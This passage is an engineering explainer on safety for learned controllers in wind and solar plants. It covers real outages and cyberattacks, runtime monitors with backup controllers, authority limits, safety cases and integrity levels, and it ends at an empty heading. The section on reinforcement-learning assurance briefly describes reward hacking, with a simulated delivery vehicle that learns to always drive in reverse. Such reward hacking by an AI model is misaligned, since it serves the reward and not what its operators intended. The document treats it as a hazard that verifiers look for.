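On 25 August 2007, a Siemens turbine at the Klondike III wind farm in Oregon collapsed during maintenance. One technician died at the top of the tower, and another, who was climbing down inside it, was injured. Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace-safety regulator, investigated and found no structural problem with the tower.

According to the regulator, the technicians had stopped the rotor with a service brake so that one of them could enter the hub. He turned all three blades to the position where they caught the most wind, then closed the devices that isolate the pitch mechanism so that the blades could not move while he worked. He did not reopen the devices before leaving. When he released the service brake, the rotor sped up until a blade struck the tower.

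A turbine with three pitch drives can survive the failure of one, but here a single omission disabled the aerodynamic brake on all three blades. Detecting the overspeed could not have helped, because no pitch drive still worked. The service brake had held a stationary rotor, which is much easier than stopping one at high speed.

The procedures meant to prevent the error were also weak. Oregon OSHA cited Siemens for inadequate instruction and supervision, and for shortcomings in its rules for isolating hazardous energy. With an interlock that kept the service brake on until all three isolation devices were open, safety would not have depended on one person's memory. The accident involved conventional equipment and human error, but any software that controls a turbine also relies on the blades to stop it.

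### Losing contact with the plant

A turbine's emergency stop works without any outside connection because all the equipment it needs is inside the turbine. The plant still needs a rule for what happens to ordinary settings sent remotely, such as an output cap or a yaw offset, when it loses contact with its operator. It can hold the last setting, ramp to a preset output or stop.

| Response | Main advantage | Main risk |
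|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | A brief interruption changes nothing | The setting becomes outdated |
| Ramp to a preset output | The grid operator knows what to expect | The preset may not suit the day's conditions |
| Stop | The plant no longer runs without supervision | The grid loses supply, and restarting may require visits |

An operator might cap a 100 MW wind farm at 40 MW because a power line is out of service. If the farm then loses communication, keeping the cap protects the remaining line. But if the farm loses communication while running at 100 MW and the line fails an hour later, holding its output leaves it producing 60 MW too much. Ramping to a preset 40 MW protects the remaining line in both cases, but the farm produces less than it could whenever all lines are working. Ramping down from 100 MW at 5 MW a minute takes 12 minutes, which gives the grid operator time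 to find other supply.

Yaw offsets become outdated much faster. A turbine that keeps a 20-degree offset after the wind has stopped blowing along the row loses up to 17% of its power, and no turbine behind it benefits. A wake-steering program that runs outside the turbine should therefore attach an expiry time to each offset. If no new command arrives within a few minutes, the turbine can turn back to face the wind. The expiry time also prevents an old command from taking effect when the connection returns.

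Stopping a plant when it loses communication makes sense if the plant cannot operate safely without the connection, for instance because its only fire alarm goes to a remote control room. For most plants, stopping automatically because a modem has failed is a poor response. A tracker row that stows itself when its radio fails is a reasonable exception, since it may have lost its only source of hail warnings.

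On 24 February 2022, a cyberattack disabled part of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the German manufacturer Enercon used to reach about 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts (GW). Enercon lost remote monitoring and control, but the turbines continued to generate in automatic mode. Restoring the connections took weeks, partly because technicians had to replace modems at the sites.

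If these turbines had stopped when they lost contact while running at 25% of capacity, the grid would have lost 2.75 GW. The continental European grid keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW, so on a windier day the loss could have exceeded the reserve.

The outage still reduced safety margins. A turbine that stopped with a minor fault would have waited for a technician to visit instead of being reset remotely, and staff could no longer see whether a bearing was heating up. Predictive maintenance depends on the same connection as remote control unless the turbine stores its records locally and can send them later.

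Attackers did more direct damage in Poland on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, reported attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a heating plant and a manufacturer. The grid operator could no longer monitor or control the wind and solar farms remotely, but they kept producing electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers could have interrupted generation, but that losing all of these farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

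Enercon's turbines had lost a communication service, but their controllers were intact. According to CERT Polska, the attackers in Poland damaged control equipment, including some protection relays, at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. An on-site fallback offers little security if an attacker can alter it through the same network as the main controller. At a minimum, the turbine's overspeed protection should have no connection that lets someone outside change its limits.

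Neither incident involved machine learning. Both plants' ordinary automation kept them running without a remote operator, but a plant could lose that ability if its owner moved control decisions to an outside server. The turbine or plant would then need a simple controller of its own (see the next section).

### When many plants trip together

A plant that disconnects to protect itself can endanger the grid if many others disconnect at the same time. South Australia lost power in this way on 28 September 2016. Storms, including tornadoes, brought down transmission lines and caused six voltage dips within about two minutes. At first, the wind turbines stayed connected through the dips, as their operators intended.

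Many of the turbines also counted the dips, and their protection settings allowed only a limited number within a given period. The limit made sense for a single turbine because each dip stresses its equipment. But when the count passed the limit at nine wind farms, the farms cut their combined output by 456 MW, about a quarter of the state's demand, in less than seven seconds.

Power then surged through the main connection from neighbouring Victoria. The connection's protection disconnected it in less than a second, and all of South Australia, with around 850,000 customers, lost supply. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had not known about the limit on repeated dips, because it did not appear in the turbine models AEMO used to plan for faults. AEMO's modelling indicated that South Australia would have stayed connected if the wind farms had not reduced their output. Operators later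 changed the settings so that the turbines could ride through more dips.

In the blackout across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, by contrast, the voltage was too high. Grids control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. A plant that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down, so when it disconnects, the voltage rises. More plants then reach their overvoltage limits and disconnect.

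Within about 20 seconds, at least 2.2 GW of generation in southern Spain had disconnected. A few seconds later, the rest of the Iberian grid collapsed. The expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identified a cascade of overvoltages, a cause it had not previously seen in a European blackout. The Spanish government's investigation found that the grid had too little voltage control that day. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they were required to, and some generators disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted limit. Most wind and solar plants operated with a fixed ratio of reactive to real power, as the rules then required, so they did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage rose.

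A simple formula explains how a modest loss can turn into a blackout. If every megawatt that disconnects causes another g megawatts to disconnect, an initial loss L grows to

L + gL + g²L + … = L/(1 − g),

as long as g is less than 1. With g = 0.5, a loss of 200 MW grows to 400 MW. With g = 0.9 it grows to 2,000 MW, and if g reaches 1 the cascade continues until nothing is left to disconnect. In a real grid g changes from second to second, but settings affect it a great deal. Plants with identical limits disconnect together, while plants with different limits and delays give other equipment time to respond.

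Germany recognised this problem before it caused a blackout. Its rules had required small solar plants to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. After rapid growth in rooftop solar, a single rise in frequency could have removed gigawatts of generation at once. From 2012, the government required owners to retrofit several hundred thousand plants with more varied disconnection settings.

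The disconnections in South Australia and Iberia came from protection settings, grid rules and ordinary automation, and the official findings do not attribute either blackout to machine learning. Learned protection could create the same kind of risk if a manufacturer installs one model across a large fleet. Suppose an update makes an arc detector mistake a common grid disturbance for an arc. If 200,000 inverters of 10 kW each run that update, one such disturbance could disconnect 2 GW of generation in full sun. Many of the inverters would then try to reconnect after the same delay, and their sudden return could cause another disturbance.

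A test on one inverter cannot reveal the risk of many shutting down together, because a single unit that stops when it detects a signal resembling an arc is working as designed. The manufacturer has to test how the whole fleet responds to the same disturbance, and the grid operator needs a model that includes the protection settings. Releasing updates in stages limits how many inverters can share a new error, and random reconnection delays spread out their return to the grid.

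## Supervising a learned controller and switching to a backup

When the fault is limited to the learned controller, switching to a simpler one can avoid the lost output and tower loads of an emergency stop. A runtime monitor triggers the switch. It must do so while the simpler controller can still keep the machine safe, which may be well before any measurement looks alarming.

### The supervised loop

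At each control step, the software goes through the same sequence:

1. It reads the sensors and estimates the machine's state s, such as its rotor speed, blade angle and wind.
2. The learned controller proposes an action a.
3. The monitor uses a model to work out F(s, a), the set of all states the machine could be in at the next step if it carried out a. The set has many members because the wind may change in the meantime.
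4. The monitor checks whether the backup could keep the machine safe from every one of those states.
5. If it could, the machine carries out a. If even one state fails the check, the machine carries out the backup's action u instead.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, write this rule as

applied action = a if F(s, a) ⊆ D, and u otherwise.

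D is the backup's domain, the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. F(s, a) ⊆ D means that every member of F(s, a) is also in D.

If the machine starts in D, it never leaves D. At each step, either the monitor accepts a, having checked that the next state is in D, or the backup acts, which keeps the machine in D by the definition of D. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain that controller without repeating the proof. The argument does require F, D and the backup to be correct.

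Like the safety envelope in the previous section, D is smaller than the set of states within the physical limits. On the same 5 MW turbine, if the blades start to move half a second after a command, the rotor gains another 8.4% of rated speed. With a structural limit of 126%, D therefore ends at about 117.6%. A monitor that checks once a second can accept learned actions only up to about 110%, because the generator could fail just after a check and the rotor could gain 7.5% before the next one.

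### Simplex and shielding

The loop comes from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while a system was running. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller and a monitor that chooses between them. In the traditional form described in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the monitor and the simple controller in advance.

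Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A shield can remove unsafe actions before the controller chooses, replace an unsafe choice with the backup's action, or change it to the nearest safe one. It can also operate during training, which would make learning on a real farm less risky. If the shield is added only after training, the controller has not learned to work with its interventions and may perform poorly. Jin and colleagues therefore simulate the next few steps with the shield active and pick the safe action that leads to the most reward.

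Engineers can compute D in advance or check it during operation, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the trade-off. A region computed in advance is quick to check, but for a complex machine the calculation may be intractable or give a region much smaller than the true one. Checking during operation means simulating the backup forward from each proposed state to see whether it reaches a condition known to be safe. This handles complex machines better, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

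A small D makes the backup take over needlessly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with several backup controllers, and the software combines their safe regions to suit the situation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the backup safe in advance by checking its commands during operation. A neural network can then serve as the backup, even if some of its commands are unsafe.

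A learned controller still needs testing before installation, even with a supervisor and a backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats Simplex as a complement to tests and proofs, which supply the monitor's limits and thresholds.

### Three triggers for the switch

The loop above uses physical limits to decide when to switch to the backup. If the model covers everything that can happen and the backup works, the machine never exceeds those limits. For a wind farm, the model would need to include gusts, wakes and worn parts. Some researchers therefore base the switch on signals from the learned controller itself.

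One such signal is the controller's uncertainty. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trained a controller for simulated local power networks. The larger one has 907 connection points and 51 solar units, and the controller also sets generators, batteries and voltage equipment. Several neural networks forecast the total future reward of each proposed action. Each runs several times with some of its connections randomly switched off, which gives B forecasts, each a probability distribution. The uncertainty score measures how much they disagree:

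U(s, a) = (1/B) Σ W(P_b, P̄)²,

where P_b is one forecast, P̄ is their average and W is a distance between distributions. If three forecasts were single numbers, 9, 10 and 11, the score would be (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. For 4, 10 and 16 it would be 24, although the average is still 10. When the score reaches a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over and calculates the cheapest settings that respect the network's limits.

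Zhang collected critical calibration states, in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller, and set the threshold so that a chosen share ε of these states scored below it. With ε = 0.10 and 1,000 critical states, about 900 would trigger the fallback.

In the test with this setting, the fallback took over in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost, which penalises voltage violations and overloads. With ε = 0.20, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. Much of this improvement comes from using the fallback so often. If the fallback removes all the excess cost whenever it runs, switching at random in 75.8% of episodes would remove about 76% of it. On that assumption, the uncertainty score improves on random switching by about 18 percentage points at the first setting and 26 at the second.

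Zhang also found that unfamiliar conditions are not necessarily harmful. Standard novelty detectors recognised unfamiliar episodes nearly as well as the uncertainty score did, but their scores had a weak negative correlation with lost reward, around −0.2, compared with 0.61 for the uncertainty score. A monitor that checks only for unusual data could therefore switch to the backup when conditions are harmless and fail to switch when they are harmful.

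The 90% coverage applies only to the calibration states, which Zhang created from simulated events such as demand surges and sudden losses of solar power. It is not guaranteed under distribution shift. Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so that a threshold of 1 catches 90% of the states. If a new kind of fault produces critical states with scores spread evenly from 0 to 2, the monitor misses half of them. The score can also stay low because networks trained on the same data agree on a wrong forecast.

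The remaining trigger is a learned value estimate, a single forecast of future reward. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, use it to choose between a learned controller and a fallback that reliably brings a system to a goal, such as balancing a pendulum upright. The program remembers the best value so far, v†. It uses the learned controller if

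v̂(s) ≥ v† + ν,

where v̂(s) is the estimate for the current state and ν is a minimum improvement. It then raises v† to the new value. Otherwise it normally uses the fallback, but it still picks the learned controller with a probability that shrinks over time.

The guarantee holds because the learned controller eventually stops acting. The proof assumes that v̂ has an upper bound, so it can improve by ν only a limited number of times, and that the random choices become rare fast enough for their total to be finite. Once the learned controller stops, the fallback runs alone and reaches the goal as reliably as it would have from the start, provided it can do so from any state.

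This is a poor fit for a wind farm that runs for years. If the estimate starts at −10 and cannot exceed 0, and ν is 0.01 as in the experiments, improvement can give the learned controller at most 1,000 steps, or 2.8 hours with ten-second steps. In the least cautious setting tested, random choices would give it about 9,500 steps on average, or 26 hours. The farm would then run on its fallback permanently unless someone restarted the program.

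The tests were much shorter than that, with the longest ending after 1,000 steps. At that point, the program in its least cautious setting still had an 86% chance of choosing the learned controller at random. Some runs with partly trained controllers failed to reach the goal, and Bolychev and colleagues explain that the guarantee can need more steps than an episode contains. In the most cautious setting, which made no random choices, every run reached the goal.

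Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, extend the theory and tests, but state that the method does not detect or prevent limit violations. A turbine could therefore exceed its structural limit before reaching a normal speed.

| Trigger | What it requires | What it promises if the requirements hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | An accurate model and a backup that works throughout D | The machine stays within its limits | Errors in the model |
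| Uncertainty | Critical calibration states like those met in use | The fallback covers a chosen share of critical states | Forecasts that agree but are wrong |
| Value estimate | A backup that reaches the goal from any state | The machine eventually reaches its goal | It may break limits on the way |

For a turbine, only the physical-limit check can justify a safety claim. An uncertainty score is still useful because it can trigger the switch to the backup controller before a poor action wastes energy or brings the turbine close to a limit.

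### Authority limits

The simplest defence needs no forecast. An engineer fixes how far, how fast and for how long the learned controller may move a setting, and ordinary software enforces the limits. Take a wake-steering controller that updates a 2.5 MW turbine's yaw offset every ten seconds, with these limits:

- The offset may not exceed 15 degrees either way.
- It may change by at most 1 degree per step.
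- The turbine may spend at most 274 hours a year with an offset.

If θ is the present offset and a is the proposed one, both in degrees, the software commands

u = min(15, θ + 1, max(−15, θ − 1, a)).

Suppose the turbine's offset is 4 degrees and the learned controller wrongly outputs 28 degrees. The command rises one degree at a time, so the monitor has 110 seconds to detect the fault before the offset reaches its 15-degree cap.

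The 274 hours come from a fatigue budget. The budget assumes that any offset raises blade loads by 10%, which multiplies the damage per hour by about 2.6 as calculated earlier, and that the owner accepts 5% more damage a year. If h is the permitted share of time, 1.6h = 0.05, so h is 3.1%. At 15 degrees, the turbine loses 9.9% of its power under the cosine-cubed rule. Even if the controller used its whole allowance when the turbine would otherwise run at full power, the loss would be about 68 megawatt-hours, worth $2,700. This bound holds however bad the learned controller is, but a misdirected wake could also reduce the next turbine's output.

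Within these limits, a controller that alternates between demands of +28 and −28 degrees would still move the nacelle by 1 degree every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. A cap on yaw movements per hour would prevent this. The software should also count how often it cuts a command back, since a controller that is constantly at its limit has probably failed and should be removed from control. An offset cap relies on the wind vane, so it must be set below the turbine's own limit by at least the largest plausible vane error.

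Authority limits work well for yaw because a turbine that stays facing the wind is safe. They are less suitable for blade pitch, where doing too little can be as dangerous as doing too much. If a gust requires the blades to pitch quickly by 10 degrees and the software allows only 2, the limit causes the rotor to overspeed. Designers can instead restrict a pitch controller through its structure. In a design by Coquelet, a neural network adjusts a basic periodic pitch signal, and simpler software handles the low-level control.

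### Where these methods have been tried

No one appears to have published a test of a runtime monitor switching control from a learned controller to a backup on a working wind or solar plant. The closest work has been done in simulation.

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Monitor with a fixed recovery manoeuvre | F-16 aircraft in service |
| Jäger and colleagues' combined backups | Mobile robots, with injected faults |
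| Mehmood and colleagues' runtime checks | Case studies of robot teams and F-16 groups |
| Jin and colleagues' shield | Simple grid worlds |
| Zhang's uncertainty trigger | Simulated power networks that include solar |
| Value-estimate wrapper | Four simulated control tasks |
| Coquelet's restricted pitch control | A simulated wind turbine |

The aircraft system shows that the pattern can work outside a simulator. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. The automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. However, the primary controller was a person, and the backup only had to perform one fixed manoeuvre, whereas a wind farm's backup may have to run for days.

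The designers put preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because, as one pilot indicated, a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Plant owners would also be tempted to switch off a backup system if needless handovers reduced output.

### How a fallback fails

A faulty shared sensor can mislead both the monitor and the backup, causing the monitor to approve harmful actions. The F-16 system checks that its components are responding and that their readings are plausible, and it does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That is reasonable with a pilot on board, but disabling the monitor on an unattended turbine would leave the learned controller unsupervised. The turbine should instead switch to a fallback that does not need the failed sensor, or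 stop.

An inaccurate safety model can make the monitor wait too long before switching to the backup. In the rotor example, D ended at 117.6% because the model assumed the blades would begin to move within half a second. If cold hydraulic oil stretches that delay to one second, a rotor at 117.6% reaches almost 130% and exceeds its structural limit. Hobbs and colleagues recommend models that include a range of possible behaviour. A wider range gives more safety margin but makes D smaller, so the learned controller runs less often and the plant earns less.

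Near the boundary of D, the system can switch rapidly between the learned controller and the backup. Suppose a wake-steering controller trained in winds up to 15 m/s hands over above that speed and resumes below it. In a gusty wind around 15 m/s, the system could switch many times an hour, issuing new yaw commands each time. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it, such as a ten-minute average below 13 m/s. The system can also latch, staying on the backup until a separate release condition is met or a person resets it.

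Another remedy is a filter that changes each command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters produce smooth commands and eliminate rapid switching, but Jäger and colleagues list rapid switching among the filters' drawbacks. The disagreement may come from implementation, since a filter that produces smooth commands in theory can still make them jump when it runs in discrete steps.

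Switching to the backup can jolt the turbine. If the learned controller holds the blades at 12 degrees and the backup would set them to 9, an immediate switch moves them in under half a second. A conventional pitch controller also adds up past errors in rotor speed. If it kept adding them while another controller was running the turbine, its first command could be extreme. Engineers can reset the sum so that the backup starts from the current blade angle and moves gradually to its own setting. Over 30 seconds, the 3-degree change happens at a tenth of a degree per second. In an emergency there is no time for this, which is another reason to switch early.

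A backup that rarely runs can fail without anyone noticing. If it develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average and is tested yearly, each fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the backup is out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4%. A software update can also leave the backup with old settings for a turbine that now behaves differently. RES's wake-steering trial avoided this problem because the farm returned to ordinary control every 50 minutes. After the trial, an owner could keep switching between the two modes less often, which would test the backup regularly and keep measuring the gain from wake steering.

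### A backup that learns from normal operation

The American patent *Learning-based backup controller for a wind turbine* (2024) describes a design in which the backup is itself a learned controller. The European Patent Office granted a counterpart, *Learning-Based Backup Controller for a Wind Turbine* (2023), in September 2024. The American patent contains no test results, and a patent is not evidence that any turbine uses the design.

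While the turbine runs normally, a neural network records the main controller's inputs and outputs, including power, pitch angle, generator speed and wind speed. It learns to predict how much the main controller would change a setting such as blade pitch or generator torque. When a cyberattack, hardware failure or other fault makes the main controller unavailable, the network takes over until that controller is available again. The inventors expect predicting changes to be more robust than predicting the settings themselves, because the turbine may differ somewhat from the one in the training data.

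The proposal addresses a real problem. An owner may have turbines from another manufacturer and no access to the models behind their control software. A conventional backup would then be difficult to write, but recorded behaviour is much easier to obtain.

But the network learns from normal operation, so its training data may barely cover the abnormal conditions in which it takes over. If lightning damages the main controller, for example, the backup has to start working during a storm, possibly with damaged sensors. An attacker who alters the main controller's commands for a month without being detected could also train the backup to copy them. Because the network predicts changes in blade angle, small errors can accumulate. A constant error of 0.05 degrees per second moves the blades 3 degrees in a minute unless the network reacts to the resulting change in rotor speed.

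The patent also allows the network to keep training during the outage, when it no longer has a working controller to copy. It suggests that people could label the new data, but they would have to work out the correct pitch and torque commands during an incident. Freezing the network at a version that engineers tested before the outage would be safer.

Runtime checks like those of Mehmood and colleagues could in principle catch the backup's unsafe commands, but they would need a model of the turbine, and the lack of one is the patent's main reason for using a learned backup. An owner without such a model could still apply authority limits and run the turbine at reduced power, with the protection system independent of both controllers.

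## Building the safety case

Authority limits, a backup controller and a separate protection system each reduce risk, but an owner still has to show that together they reduce it enough. Engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Standards and regulations already require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control.

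### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They build a case from three elements: claims, evidence and arguments. A claim states that the system has some property. Evidence is a fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. "The turbine is safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into subclaims until they can check each one directly. Any claim they leave unsupported is an assumption.

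A safety case might claim that a yaw controller never turns a turbine more than 15 degrees out of the wind. The evidence might be a test in which engineers feed thousands of extreme commands into the software that enforces the limit. The argument is that this software uses only the present offset and the proposed one, so the test covers every case that matters. The assumption is that the measured offset is the real one. If the wind vane has slipped, the turbine can exceed the limit even though the software passed every test.

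Bloomfield and colleagues also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold. Some contradict the claim outright, such as strain gauge readings that show more blade fatigue than the case allows. Others only weaken the support for it, such as learning that nobody calibrated the gauge. Listing these doubts makes a case easier to criticise, which is useful because the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead.

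### The six stages of AMLAS

Conventional methods for assuring software assume that developers break requirements down until each one corresponds to a piece of code, that people can read that code, and that standard measures show how much of it the tests covered. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) points out that none of these assumptions holds for machine learning. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, and a test can run every line of its code without revealing much about what it will do.

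Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for this problem, and first published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages run alongside development, and if one stage reveals a problem, the team goes back to an earlier one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a program that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car.

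In the first stage, scoping, the team starts from the hazards of the whole system and works out which safety requirements the learned component has to meet. In the wildfire case, the emergency services had to learn of a fire within three hours of its start. Hawkins and colleagues did not assign this requirement to the learned component, because it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes overhead. They did assign the component a share of other requirements, including finding 95% of the active fires that the satellites photograph.

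The team then turns the requirements into measures that suit a model. The stop-sign detector must find a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues combine these measures into one score, which must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. A combined score can hide a poor balance between misses and false detections, as the CARE score did for turbine faults, so the developer must show that a model scoring above 0.90 also meets the three original requirements.

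In the data stage, the team checks four properties. Each has an obvious counterpart in wind power:

- Relevance: the data resembles what the model will meet in use. Records from a 3 MW turbine may be a poor guide to a 2 MW one.
- Accuracy: the labels and measurements are right. A status code that was never updated fails this test.
- Balance: there are enough examples of each kind of case, including rare faults.
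- Completeness: the data covers the whole range of conditions, such as winter, curtailment and full power.

During training, developers log each design decision and use held-out test data to choose between several candidate models. An independent team then verifies the chosen model on data the developers have never seen, which should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. For the stop-sign detector, the verifiers add fog until the model fails and compare that level with the worst fog they expect on the road. They can also try mathematical proof, but current techniques do not scale to many industrial networks.

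The last stage covers deployment. If the car's small computer stores the network's numbers at lower precision than the development machine, the team has to repeat the tests on that computer. The team also records every assumption about hardware, sensors and surroundings, and monitors whether each one still holds. Deployment can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed, as it did for a prostate-cancer support system already in clinical use. One such hazard was a correct diagnosis with incompletely marked tissue.

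### What reinforcement learning complicates

AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, where each training example has a right answer. A wake-steering controller has no right answer to learn from at each moment, because whether it was good to turn a turbine depends on what the wake does several minutes later. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the method to judge whole sequences of actions.

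The data stage changes most. A controller trained by trial and error generates its own data, usually in a simulator, so the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of collecting three datasets. Accuracy now means that the simulator behaves like the real machine. This is hard to achieve for wake steering because the simulators compared earlier disagreed most when the turbines were turned. Verifiers also have to look for reward hacking, in which a controller earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse.

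Their worked example is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
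| Hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed in random trials but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage. For a wind farm, an equivalent test would start each trial with the wind direction about to cross the line of the turbine row, where the best yaw offset changes sign.

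The passing results are also weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. An average of 15.9 steps also does not show that every mission stayed under 20. As printed, the formulas in the verifiers' mathematical check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they would require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the paper. But a formal proof applies only to the property as written, so a second person should check that it is the right one.

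A controller that keeps learning after installation is even harder to assure. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) proposes an argument with four parts: the present configuration is safe, each change to it is safe, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state, and that state is itself safe. Every update then needs its own evidence. Freezing the controller before installation removes most of this work, but the controller then cannot adapt to worn blades or new turbines nearby.

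### Integrity levels

Many safety cases rest partly on IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the standard covers emergency shutdown systems and decision-support tools whose errors could affect safety. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each higher level sets a stricter limit on how often a safety function may fail.

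| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Functions needed more often: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

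Designers choose the level from the risk. Suppose a turbine would overspeed dangerously once every ten years without protection, and the owner accepts one such event per 10,000 turbine-years. The overspeed protection may then fail at most

0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in 1,000 demands, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

These numbers suit hardware that fails at random. IEC 61508 classes software faults as systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or the way people work. The standard therefore also prescribes development methods, which become stricter at higher levels. A network's wrong output is a systematic failure too, because a frozen network makes the same error every time it receives the same input. Three copies would all give the same wrong command, so voting between them would not help. But many of the prescribed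 methods, such as tracing each requirement to code, have no clear equivalent for a trained network.

*AI at work* (2021) noted that IEC 61508 did not account for AI, let alone systems that learn. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes the same gap and concludes that developers will have to fill it with alternative safety arguments.

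ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is the main international guidance on building the safety case. It sorts AI technology into classes by how well it can comply with existing safety standards, and into usage levels by its effect on the final system. Together, the class and usage level give a rough indication of risk. Where a technology cannot comply directly, TR 5469 divides its realisation into three stages and describes how to derive acceptance criteria for each. It also covers designs in which a conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls, the arrangement most relevant to a learned yaw controller. For systems that continue to learn, it states that verification becomes less reliable as their behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

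TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, that will set them. The project for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* began in May 2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, developers are to use it together with existing functional-safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. TR 5469 was still current in August 2026, and as of October no part of TS 22440 appears to have been published. An owner writing a safety case now therefore has guidance, but no finished international requirements for AI in safety functions generally.

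### How many hours without a failure are enough

An owner might hope to avoid these difficulties by running the learned controller for long enough. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, this chance has to be no more than 5%, so

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

The least demanding limit for a function in frequent use is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the top of the SIL 1 range. Showing that the controller meets it takes about 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 34 turbine-years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours. The SIL 3 range starts at one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, and showing that the controller meets that limit would take 3,400 turbine-years without a failure.

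If a controller runs for 1,100 hours without a dangerous failure, about as long as IAV's field test of a conventional controller, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its dangerous failure rate is below about 0.003 per hour. A controller that failed dangerously once every 15 days on average would still have a 5% chance of completing the run without such a failure.

A farm of 100 turbines would collect 34 turbine-years in about four months, but those hours are weaker evidence than they seem. They might all fall in one summer, and a storm that causes the software to make errors on one turbine would probably do so on every turbine at once. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, so the count restarts when the controller is retrained. Most of the evidence for a learned controller therefore has to come from other sources, and the easiest way to reduce the amount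 needed is to make the safety claims depend on simpler equipment.

### A worked case for a yaw controller

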